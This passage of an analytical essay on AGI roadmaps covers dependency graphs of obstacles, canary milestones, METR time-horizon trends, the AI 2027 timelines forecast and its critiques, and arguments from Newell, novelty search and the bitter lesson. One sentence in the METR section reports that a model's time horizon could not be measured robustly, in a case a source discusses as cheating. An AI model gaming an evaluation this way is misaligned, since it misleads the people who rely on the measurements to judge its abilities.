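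This works only if enough time passes between the canary and its consequences. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress, and suggest adding estimates of the delay to future graphs. They also favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, since watching a few unimportant areas does less harm than missing an important one. The method also carries a risk, because a list of the milestones that unlock the most others is a good research plan for anyone who wants to build the system sooner. Cremer and Whittlestone think the benefits of public debate probably outweigh this risk, but no one has measured either effect.

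They also consider whether a wrong map could be worse than none, by drawing attention and money to the wrong area. They answer that researchers already follow private maps when they choose projects, and that a group working through a structured process should make fewer mistakes. This is plausible but untested, and they accept that only trials and a record of the graph's predictions can settle it.

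### How one new route changes the priorities

A graph of obstacles needs to distinguish prerequisites from alternatives. For example, suppose four obstacles remain before an agent can keep a firm's books for a year. The graph then has five nodes, one for each obstacle and one for the goal.

| Node | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Weight updating: learning from experience by changing the weights | Nothing else on the map |
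| Reliable notes: keeping accurate written records in files | Nothing else on the map |
| Memory of earlier months | Weight updating |
| Error correction | Memory of earlier months |
| Goal: a year of bookkeeping | Error correction, and reliable notes for the auditor |

On this map, weight updating seems to matter most, because memory, error correction and the goal all depend on it. Suppose a team then shows that an agent can use reliable notes to remember earlier months. This adds one arrow, from notes to memory, as an alternative to weight updating. The goal requires reliable notes anyway, so weight updating is no longer necessary for anything.

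To show how the priorities change, this example uses invented chances of overcoming each obstacle within five years, provided its prerequisites are met: 30% for weight updating, 80% for notes, 90% for memory and 70% for error correction. If these chances are independent, the chance of reaching the goal on the original map is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 15%. The new route doesn't require weight updating, which removes the factor of 0.3 and raises the chance to about 50%. The next table shows what happens if a team is certain to overcome one of the obstacles.

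| Obstacle certain to fall | Chance of success, original map | Chance of success, with the new route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 50% |
| Weight updating | 50% | 50% |
| Reliable notes | 19% | 63% |
| Memory of earlier months | 17% | 56% |
| Error correction | 22% | 72% |

Work on weight updating goes from being by far the most useful research for this goal to being worthless for it. Error correction becomes the most useful obstacle to work on, even though reliable notes now have more arrows leading out of them, because reliable notes are already likely to be achieved. Notes would be the better early warning sign, since achieving them makes everything else possible. A research team choosing what to work on needs to know how hard each obstacle is as well as where it stands in the graph.

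Counting arrows would not reveal the change, because on both maps weight updating leads to memory, and through memory to error correction and the goal. The planner has to mark the two arrows into memory as alternatives. Cremer and Whittlestone account for alternatives in one of their two criteria for a canary, which requires that a node control access to later milestones and that no other pathway reach them. Their other criterion, a large number of outgoing arrows, does not require the absence of other pathways.

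### Twenty-three separate constraints

The search for canaries would make little sense if progress on one obstacle never carried over to others. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, makes a similar claim in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). He argues that general intelligence has 23 "structural constraints" and that none can be reduced to another, so no single technical advance can produce AGI. The constraints range from symbol grounding (how words connect to the things they refer to) to incentive compatibility, which includes reasoning about agents who have private information and their own interests.

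Bakshi began with 30 candidate constraints and examined them from the viewpoints of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi kept a constraint if it seemed necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to its own level of description, and supported by at least two research traditions. Mergers and other changes left 23 constraints. Bakshi analyses six of them in depth and treats the other 17 as provisional.

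The argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that because money can consist of coins, paper or electronic records, no physical description of these materials could replace what economists know about money. Bakshi argues by analogy that an account of how a system computes would not explain how it takes part in institutions, and that solving one problem would leave the other unsolved.

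But one ability can depend on another that is quite different from it. A law student needs to be able to read, for example, even though knowing how to read doesn't teach anyone law. Bakshi's descriptions contain such links. Having a body is one route to symbol grounding but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so a graph would show it as an alternative. Shared meaning among agents is a precondition for coordination through institutions, so a graph would show it as a prerequisite. Bakshi also concedes that some of the 23 may be preconditions for others.

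The paper states what evidence would count against it. One prediction is that gains in symbol grounding will not transfer to causal reasoning. Bakshi would abandon this prediction if scores on the two had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of frontier models within a year. This is a poor test of transfer because larger models trained on more data may improve at both for unrelated reasons. Bakshi acknowledges that shared training data complicates such comparisons. Another prediction has a more relevant test. It fails if a single innovation brings significant gains on at least three constraints at two or more levels, in a published comparison that two independent groups have reviewed.

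Bakshi cites the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, but the best entry in the 2025 competition on the second version reached only about 24%. Both versions test abstract puzzle-solving, so the drop shows that success on one set of puzzles did not carry over to a harder set. The scores don't measure transfer between, say, computation and institutions. They also predate Astra's results on the third version.

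If all 23 constraints were necessary and none helped with another, the graph would have 23 arrows pointing straight at the goal. It would contain no canaries, and difficulty would be a funder's only reason to start with one constraint rather than another. Adding just the two links from Bakshi's text would change the plan. Work on institutional coordination could wait until agents can maintain shared meanings, and a team that found another way to ground symbols could leave out the robot body unless the goal required one for some other reason.

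## Judging how far each obstacle is from being overcome

The chances of success in the bookkeeping graph were invented. On a real roadmap, someone has to estimate them, and the evidence is much better for some obstacles than for others.

### Three sizes of advance

In their article for AI Frontiers, Khoja and Hiscott first ask how large an advance each gap needs. They distinguish three sizes:

- ordinary research, which improves on known methods step by step
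- a standard breakthrough, comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024
- a paradigm shift, which reshapes the field as pretrained Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, did.

They apply these sizes to the abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points in the ten-ability scorecard.

| Gap | Size of advance | Evidence they give |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Ordinary research | On part of the SPACE benchmark, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%; people average 88.9% |
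| Visual working memory | Ordinary research | On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%; people do better |
| Invented facts | Ordinary research | GPT-5 makes up answers to over 30% of SimpleQA's questions; Claude models do so far less often |
| Hearing and speech | Ordinary research | The startup Sesame AI has better voice models than the leading AI companies |
| Speed | Ordinary research | Models get faster and cheaper every year at the same level of performance |
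| Intuitive physics | Ordinary research | On IntPhys 2, which asks whether a video is physically possible, the best models barely beat chance |
| Long-term memory storage | Standard breakthrough | Both models score zero; company leaders say they are working on it |

Only the first two rows include a measured trend, and each trend has just two points. On SPACE, models gained 27 percentage points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At that rate they would match people after another ten months, but two points are too few to tell whether the rate is steady.

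The rows on invented facts and speech rest on different evidence. Another developer has already done better, so a method exists, although a single model may not be able to combine all these strengths. The row on intuitive physics is a judgement. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to raise this score along with the others, but LeCun and other researchers have argued that the problem may need more fundamental advances.

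The view that memory storage needs only a standard breakthrough is also a judgement. Khoja and Hiscott cite the attention it gets from companies and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that many ideas close to existing ones might work. Company leaders have an interest in sounding confident about this. Even if the judgement is right, we can't predict from the size of the gap when the breakthrough will come.

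Khoja nevertheless estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article doesn't derive these percentages from the sizes of advance. If the chance of success were the same every year from October 2025, 50% by the end of 2028 would imply only about 68% by the end of 2030, so Khoja must expect the yearly chance to rise. In a later note on AI Frontiers' Substack, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

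### METR's time horizons

The main case for extrapolating from past progress is METR's series of time horizons, which began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and has AI agents attempt each task several times. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the success rate p to the human time t:

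p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* lists the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

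In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons (METR, 2026). The first four rows below come from that update. The Opus 4.6 row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
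| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a case that Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating.

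The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Models would get there around January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, and in early 2028 at 196 days. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon affects the date even more. At the slower rate, the date would be late 2028 if the true horizon is 5 hours, and late 2026 if it is 66 hours.

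### What METR says about the limits

METR has few long tasks, which are the ones that matter now. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

With so little data on the longest tasks, changes in a model's results on shorter tasks can shift its horizon in unexpected ways. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the fitted curve could drop more steeply. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

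In another METR note, one of the original paper's main authors explains that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for five hours or that a firm can hand over every shorter task. Some work needs a success rate above 98%, and METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Horizons also vary between fields, and those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

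Outside critics go further. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

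That conclusion is too strong for the growth rate. If METR overestimated how long humans take on every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious, since they could create a false recent acceleration or hide a real one. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real.

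In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolated time horizons with data on AI use inside Google and OpenAI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's series gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

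Part of this gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's testers are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even the full factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or one to three years at METR's various rates. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This would do more damage to the forecasts, because the delay will keep growing if the slower growth continues.

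### Trends, jumps and zeros

Each of METR's time horizons summarises results on many different tasks, so their smooth trend is compatible with the view of Goel, writing as shash42, that capabilities arrive in unpredictable jumps. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always fails may each need some capability that it lacks. A roadmap author needs to know which capabilities those are, although a forecaster can extrapolate the horizon without knowing.

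On the other hand, METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels. So many regular trends would be surprising if jumps were completely unpredictable. The two views are compatible if the overall rate of progress is fairly predictable but the date of any one advance is not. In that case, METR's series is useful for forecasting how much agents will improve, but much less so for predicting whether memory or error correction will improve first.

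Henning's *Continual Learning* points out that some obstacles have no trend to extrapolate, because the missing ability has a score of zero. Henning argues that if general intelligence requires continual learning, any confident date for AGI is an illusion.

On the scorecard, GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 improved on all of them except memory storage. Nobody could have told from GPT-4's scores which zero would last. But three of the four scores rose above zero within a few years, so a zero is no reason to expect a long delay. Without a trend, a forecaster can still give a wide range of dates, but will have to base it on judgement.

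Henning, like Burnell and colleagues, separates memory from learning, so even a rising storage score would not provide the missing trend data for continual learning.

### Adding up the gaps

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to combine a trend with judgements about separate obstacles. They wrote it for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every research engineer it has, with each copy working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

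The "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters use five of its seven tasks and count the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, which they think is roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. They fit an S-shaped curve to past top scores, which puts saturation in 2026, and then use their judgement to set wider ranges.

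Next they list what an agent that saturates RE-Bench would still lack. Each milestone includes the ones before it, so the agent has to reach them in order, and the total time is the sum of the times for each. The table gives estimates from Lifland and from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the agent must also do | Lifland: median (80% interval) | FutureSearch: median |
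|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete coding projects that take people about a month | 18 (2 to 144) | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in code of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Manage with a vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 2.4 |
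| Cost and speed | Work cheaply and quickly enough to meet the definition | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. These sums are only rough guides to the median total time, and they understate it because the estimates have long upper tails.

A computer simulation therefore combines the whole ranges:

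1. It draws a date for the saturation of RE-Bench and a length for each gap. The draws for the gaps have a correlation of 0.7, so if one gap takes long, the others probably do too.
2. It adds the lengths of the gaps.
3. It converts the total into calendar time. Progress speeds up as AI helps with research, but slows from the late 2020s as growth in computing power and staff becomes harder to sustain.
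4. It subtracts a few weeks or months, because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

The method estimates the probability of finishing by a given year as the share of thousands of runs that finish by then. In April 2025, Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. His revision in May moved the median to March 2030.

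The simulation makes the assumptions explicit, but many of its inputs are guesses. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that losing one source of feedback would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because that source was only a small part of the problem, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier milestones would already have covered much of it. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months, and accepted the result because it seemed about right.

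### Criticisms and replacements

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast, objecting in part that its RE-Bench curve depends on a maximum score the forecasters had guessed. The forecasters agreed that the score was a guess but thought using it was better than fitting no curve. They also accepted that their RE-Bench dates did not match their own projection of time horizons, and that it might be better to leave the benchmark out.

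Another dispute was over whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Supporters reply that an AGI might have no upper limit on task length, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually learn to manage a two-year one. That may be true eventually, but it does not show that growth has already become faster than exponential. The forecasters later withdrew one of their arguments for such growth. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found that the revised model answered some of the objections, but most still applied.

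Critics also pointed out that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The forecasters took the warning seriously but replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal. Their table includes an entry for unknown gaps, but the data don't determine its size. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for it, and FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition. They also reported a programming error that had moved the median by about nine months. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speedup halfway should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06.

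AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point. The predicted date also depends heavily on how METR's time horizon grows. According to METR's note on limitations, one setting, which controls how much harder or easier each further doubling gets, can move the date from 2028 to 2050. A 2026 update combines three methods of estimating the date, with weights that each author chooses. One of these methods uses uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up people's work.

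Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. This gives some support to the idea that progress can speed up before AI fully automates coding, but outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

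### Combining the chances

Suppose three obstacles must be overcome to build an agent, and each has a 50% chance of being overcome by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all three are overcome by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one advance would overcome all three, and none can be overcome without it, the chance is 50%, even though the individual estimates are the same.

If three obstacles each have a 50% chance of being overcome by a given date, the chance that all three are overcome by then is 12.5% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. Most real cases probably lie between the two. With the 0.7 correlation that Lifland and Jurkovic use, the chance would be about 31%. It can drop below 12.5% if the obstacles compete for the same researchers, so that progress on one delays another. A roadmap that gives a separate probability for each obstacle therefore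 needs to say how they are related before anyone can calculate a date for the goal.

Adding an obstacle that the map missed can lower the estimated chance of success or leave it unchanged. If the agent also needs a fourth ability with a 50% chance of being achieved, and the abilities are independent, the estimate falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. It stays the same only if the fourth ability is certain to be achieved whenever the other three are. Adding a missing route can raise the estimate by removing a requirement, as when the bookkeeping graph shows that notes can replace weight updating.

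The same reasoning applies to Khoja's forecast. The chance of overcoming every obstacle can't be higher than the chance of overcoming the hardest one. An AGI score of 95% requires at least half marks on every ability, so a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 requires at least a 50% chance of half marks on memory storage by then. If the chance for memory storage were 60%, the chance of closing all the other gaps, given success on memory, would have to be about 83%.

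## Choosing research from the map, and the case for working without one

To choose a project, a research group has to estimate the difference its own work would make. A forecast that an obstacle will be overcome next year is not enough to decide whether to work on it. If other groups are likely to overcome it by then anyway, one more project will change very little.

### Estimating the value of a project

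For each obstacle it could work on, the group can ask four questions:

1. How likely is the obstacle to be a bottleneck when the project produces results? A substitution experiment gives evidence about today's agents, but the group must judge whether the answer will still hold later.
2. How much sooner would someone overcome the obstacle if the group worked on it?
3. How many others are working on it, and are they trying the same approach?
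4. What would the group learn if its attempt failed?

A project's expected benefit is the chance that the obstacle will matter multiplied by the time saved. Suppose a small group wants to help build the bookkeeping agent and can work on one of two obstacles. The agent needs to remember earlier months, and it needs to tell its own mistakes from faults in the accounting software. The numbers in this example are invented.

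| | Memory of earlier months | Telling mistakes from software faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it will be a bottleneck | 80% | 30% |
| Groups already working on it | 99 | 9 |
| Time until they overcome it | 10 months | 10 months |
| Time with one more group | 9.9 months | 9 months |
| Time saved | 0.1 month | 1 month |
| **Expected time saved** | **0.08 month** | **0.3 month** |

The times hold if all groups are equally productive and never duplicate each other's work. Overcoming the memory obstacle then takes 990 months of one group's work, which 99 groups finish in 10 months and 100 groups in 9.9. The other obstacle takes only 90 months of work, so adding a tenth group shortens the time much more, from 10 months to 9.

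Many groups would choose memory because it is far more likely to matter, but the other project's expected benefit is almost four times as large. Memory would be the better choice only if the group could save more than about 0.38 months on it, or if the other obstacle had less than an 8% chance of mattering.

The estimate of time saved already accounts for crowding, so the group should not rate memory lower for it again. In practice, groups duplicate each other's work. A hundredth group may save no time if it has the same idea as the rest, but much more than a tenth of a month if it has a new method.

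These estimates are also very rough. If each figure for time saved could be three times too high or too low, the expected benefit ranges from 0.03 to 0.24 months for memory and from 0.1 to 0.9 months for the other obstacle. The ranges overlap, so a group unusually skilled in memory research could reasonably choose memory.

Overcoming an obstacle a month earlier brings the goal a month closer only if no other obstacle takes longer to overcome. If agents will have good memory in 10 months but will need 30 months to learn error correction, faster work on memory won't get the bookkeeper finished any sooner. The group therefore needs to estimate whether an obstacle will be a bottleneck in the future, and it can only partly determine this by testing current agents.

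What a group learns from a failure depends on how it sets up the project. If it tries one method and fails, others may still succeed with a different one. But suppose it starts with a one-month substitution experiment that reliably shows whether telling mistakes from software faults matters. There is a 70% chance that it doesn't, in which case the nine other groups could each drop their remaining nine months of work. That would save 81 months of one group's work, or about 57 on average, allowing for the 30% chance that the obstacle does matter. The other groups might not believe a single experiment, but a project that can remove an entry from the map may still be worth more than its direct effect on the goal.

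### How results change the map

A researcher doing incremental work can take a question from a map, such as the countdown that Goel posted as shash42, study it on current systems, and use the results to correct the map. For example, in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiments, models failed even when they had the plan, which is a reason to split an entry for "long tasks" into planning and execution.

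Results can also reveal a common cause behind several entries. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied networks that compute the same thing but organise it differently inside. One example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some networks by hand so that both sides of the V shared one mechanism, and trained others from examples. They then trained both kinds on positive values of x only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original. After many cycles, they tested whether the networks still gave the right answers for negative values.

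The hand-built networks forgot much less. Small networks that draw pictures showed a similar difference. Lehman and Stanley suggest that forgetting, poor generalisation and difficulty with continual learning may be side effects of badly organised representations. However, good organisation protected the networks only when the new training fitted it. Training could still break the symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one. The experiments used very small networks, so they are weak evidence about language models.

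Adding "well-organised representations" to the map, with tentative arrows to all three entries, would be better than merging the entries, since an agent could stop forgetting and still generalise poorly. This addition would change the choice of projects. If each of the three has an independent 30% chance of being a bottleneck, there is a 66% chance that at least one is, so work on the common cause is more likely to pay off than work on any one of them.

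### Newell's complaint about isolated experiments

The psychologist and AI researcher Allen Newell worried about what happens when nobody connects the results of separate studies. His *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) commented on a symposium of experimental psychologists whose work he admired. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, counting only those with at least one follow-up study. He also listed 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as nature versus nurture and serial versus parallel processing.

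Newell asked whether psychology would be a mature science after 30 more years of research and another hundred phenomena studied. He doubted it, because the field's either-or questions never seemed to be settled. For example, people who hear a different list of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's list and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had published hundreds of papers on this, and a new one had just offered another explanation.

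He saw two causes. People can do the same task by different methods, so experimenters who do not know which method someone used can always think of another explanation. And researchers usually carry forward only a rough summary of earlier results, such as "there are two kinds of memory", so contradictions in the details go unnoticed.

Newell proposed three remedies: building complete models that perform the experimental task, studying one complex task from every side, and building a single program that does many tasks. Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) reports that he spent much of his later career on the single program, called SOAR. Donald Dansereau's thesis shows what Newell wanted from the study of one task. Dansereau modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. He measured the time for each mental operation in separate small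 experiments, then used these times in the model to predict performance on the whole task.

A research group could test its map of the bookkeeping agent in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent's measured memory and error correction implied that it would close the accounts in 32% of months. If it closes them in only 20%, the two abilities are not independent, the measurements are wrong, or the map is missing an obstacle.

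Newell was more optimistic about AI, where new programs kept doing everything their predecessors did and more. But part of his complaint now applies to AI benchmarks. A model may solve a programming problem by working it out or by recalling a leaked answer, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, so equal scores may measure different things.

His argument supports a map that connects experiments to one overall task. It gives little support to a bare list of obstacles, because psychologists already had a long list of open questions and their answers still did not fit together.

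### Stepping stones that do not resemble the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that an ambitious goal can be a bad guide to the steps that lead to it. Their evidence comes from evolutionary algorithms, which make many variants of a program, keep those that score highest, usually on closeness to a goal, and vary them again. Selecting for closeness can trap the search. In a maze, for example, a dead end may lie very near the exit, while the real way out first leads away from it.

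Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because the early steps resemble the goal less. Humans had flatworm ancestors, but nobody selecting animals for their likeness to humans would have picked a flatworm.

Researchers sometimes avoid dead ends by setting a series of easier goals, like the milestones on a roadmap. Lehman and Stanley reply that, for ambitious goals, the right series may be difficult or impossible to know in advance.

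Their alternative, novelty search, rewards programs only for behaving differently from earlier ones. If d₁ to dₖ are the distances from a program's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours seen so far, then

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

In the maze experiments, each program controlled a simulated robot, and the program's behaviour was the robot's final position. A robot that stopped somewhere new scored highly even if it was far from the exit. The search also recorded novel behaviours so that it would not keep returning to the same places. In a separate experiment, the programs controlled a simulated two-legged robot.

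| Experiment | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 solved, after 56,334 trials on average | 40 solved, after 18,274 trials on average |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 3 solved | 39 solved |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 2 solved | 5 solved |
| Walking for 15 simulated seconds, 50 runs | 2.88 metres on average | 4.04 metres on average |

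Choosing programs at random solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, so measuring closeness to the exit didn't help there. But when the robot could leave the maze, novelty search did hardly better than measuring closeness, because it could keep finding new places outside that were no use for solving the maze.

Lehman and Stanley then tried 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved the most, but no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 steps. So giving up the goal did not make the hardest mazes reliably solvable either. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better".

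Their other main example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the site set no target and encouraged users to follow whatever interested them. Users found recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, usually through pictures that looked like something else. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that the site's algorithm could not find the skull and butterfly users had bred when researchers set those pictures as targets.

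Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that a different training method, which adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, does reproduce such pictures well. The failure in this example was therefore partly due to the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley answer that networks trained to copy the pictures are badly organised inside and forget more when trained further, which makes them a worse basis for making new pictures.

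Earle and colleagues also replaced Picbreeder's users with AI models that process images and text. The models had no target either, but their pictures were less varied and less striking than those of the human users. In one comparison, people reached a car through a face, an eye and a frog, while the models went through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Removing the goal was apparently not enough to match the human users' results, which seem to have depended largely on people's sense of what was worth pursuing.

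The maze results also apply only partly to research planning. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, but a research group may complete only a few dozen projects in its lifetime. Novelty search also needed someone to decide which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour by its distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A group looking for novel research must also judge which differences are interesting, and a map of known obstacles may help.

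This objection is strongest against plans that fund each project by how much it raises a total AGI score, or that fix a long sequence of steps many years ahead. It is much weaker against testing what limits present agents, where the next step is close enough to measure. Maps can also be useful to people who agree with the objection, because novelty search depends on a record of what it has already explored. A map that records abandoned approaches as well as popular ones shows which ideas nobody has tried.

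In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman argue that research without a fixed goal need not be aimless. A funder could follow their advice by putting most of its money into work on measured bottlenecks and some into work that looks promising but is not on the map. The experiments do not show how large the second share should be.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) objects to building human ideas about intelligence into AI systems. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if the computation available to them will stay constant, but they get far more of it over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

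His examples cover four fields:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers in the field had tried to use human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, with learning from self-play as well as search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
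- In computer vision, researchers first programmed systems to look for edges and simple shapes, and then replaced these with networks that learn what to look for.

Sutton describes a repeated pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into AI systems, which always helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He concludes that developers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, and build in only general methods that can discover such things.

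A roadmap organised by human abilities can encourage the mistake he describes, because each entry looks like a part to build. Self-conditioning, for instance, might have seemed to require a special error-removal module, but Sinha and colleagues did not find self-conditioning in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

The lesson also affects the estimate of time saved. Suppose a group can build a memory system by hand in six months, and more computation with a general training method would solve the problem in eight. The group saves at most two months, however well its system works, and saves no time if building it takes nine months instead.

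Defenders of roadmaps usually argue that a roadmap lists what an agent must be able to do and leaves open how it will learn to do it. "Improves with practice" can be an entry on a map even if the solution is a general learning method. Sutton himself later co-wrote the step-by-step Alberta Plan. His argument therefore applies most strongly to roadmaps that prescribe parts, such as a separate planner or a hand-written model of objects. It is compatible with tests of capability and with plans to improve search and learning. It also allows for a firm to build knowledge into an automated bookkeeper that it needs this year, since he accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

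There are also reasons to doubt how far the historical pattern extends. Sutton chose prominent cases that fit his conclusion and did not count cases in which built-in knowledge lasted, though by his own account modern vision networks still use convolution, a structure that people designed. In all four fields, researchers could also score an attempt quickly, as when a program wins or loses a game. Mistakes in a year of bookkeeping may take months to show up, which gives a learning method much less to learn from. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to hold.

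### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

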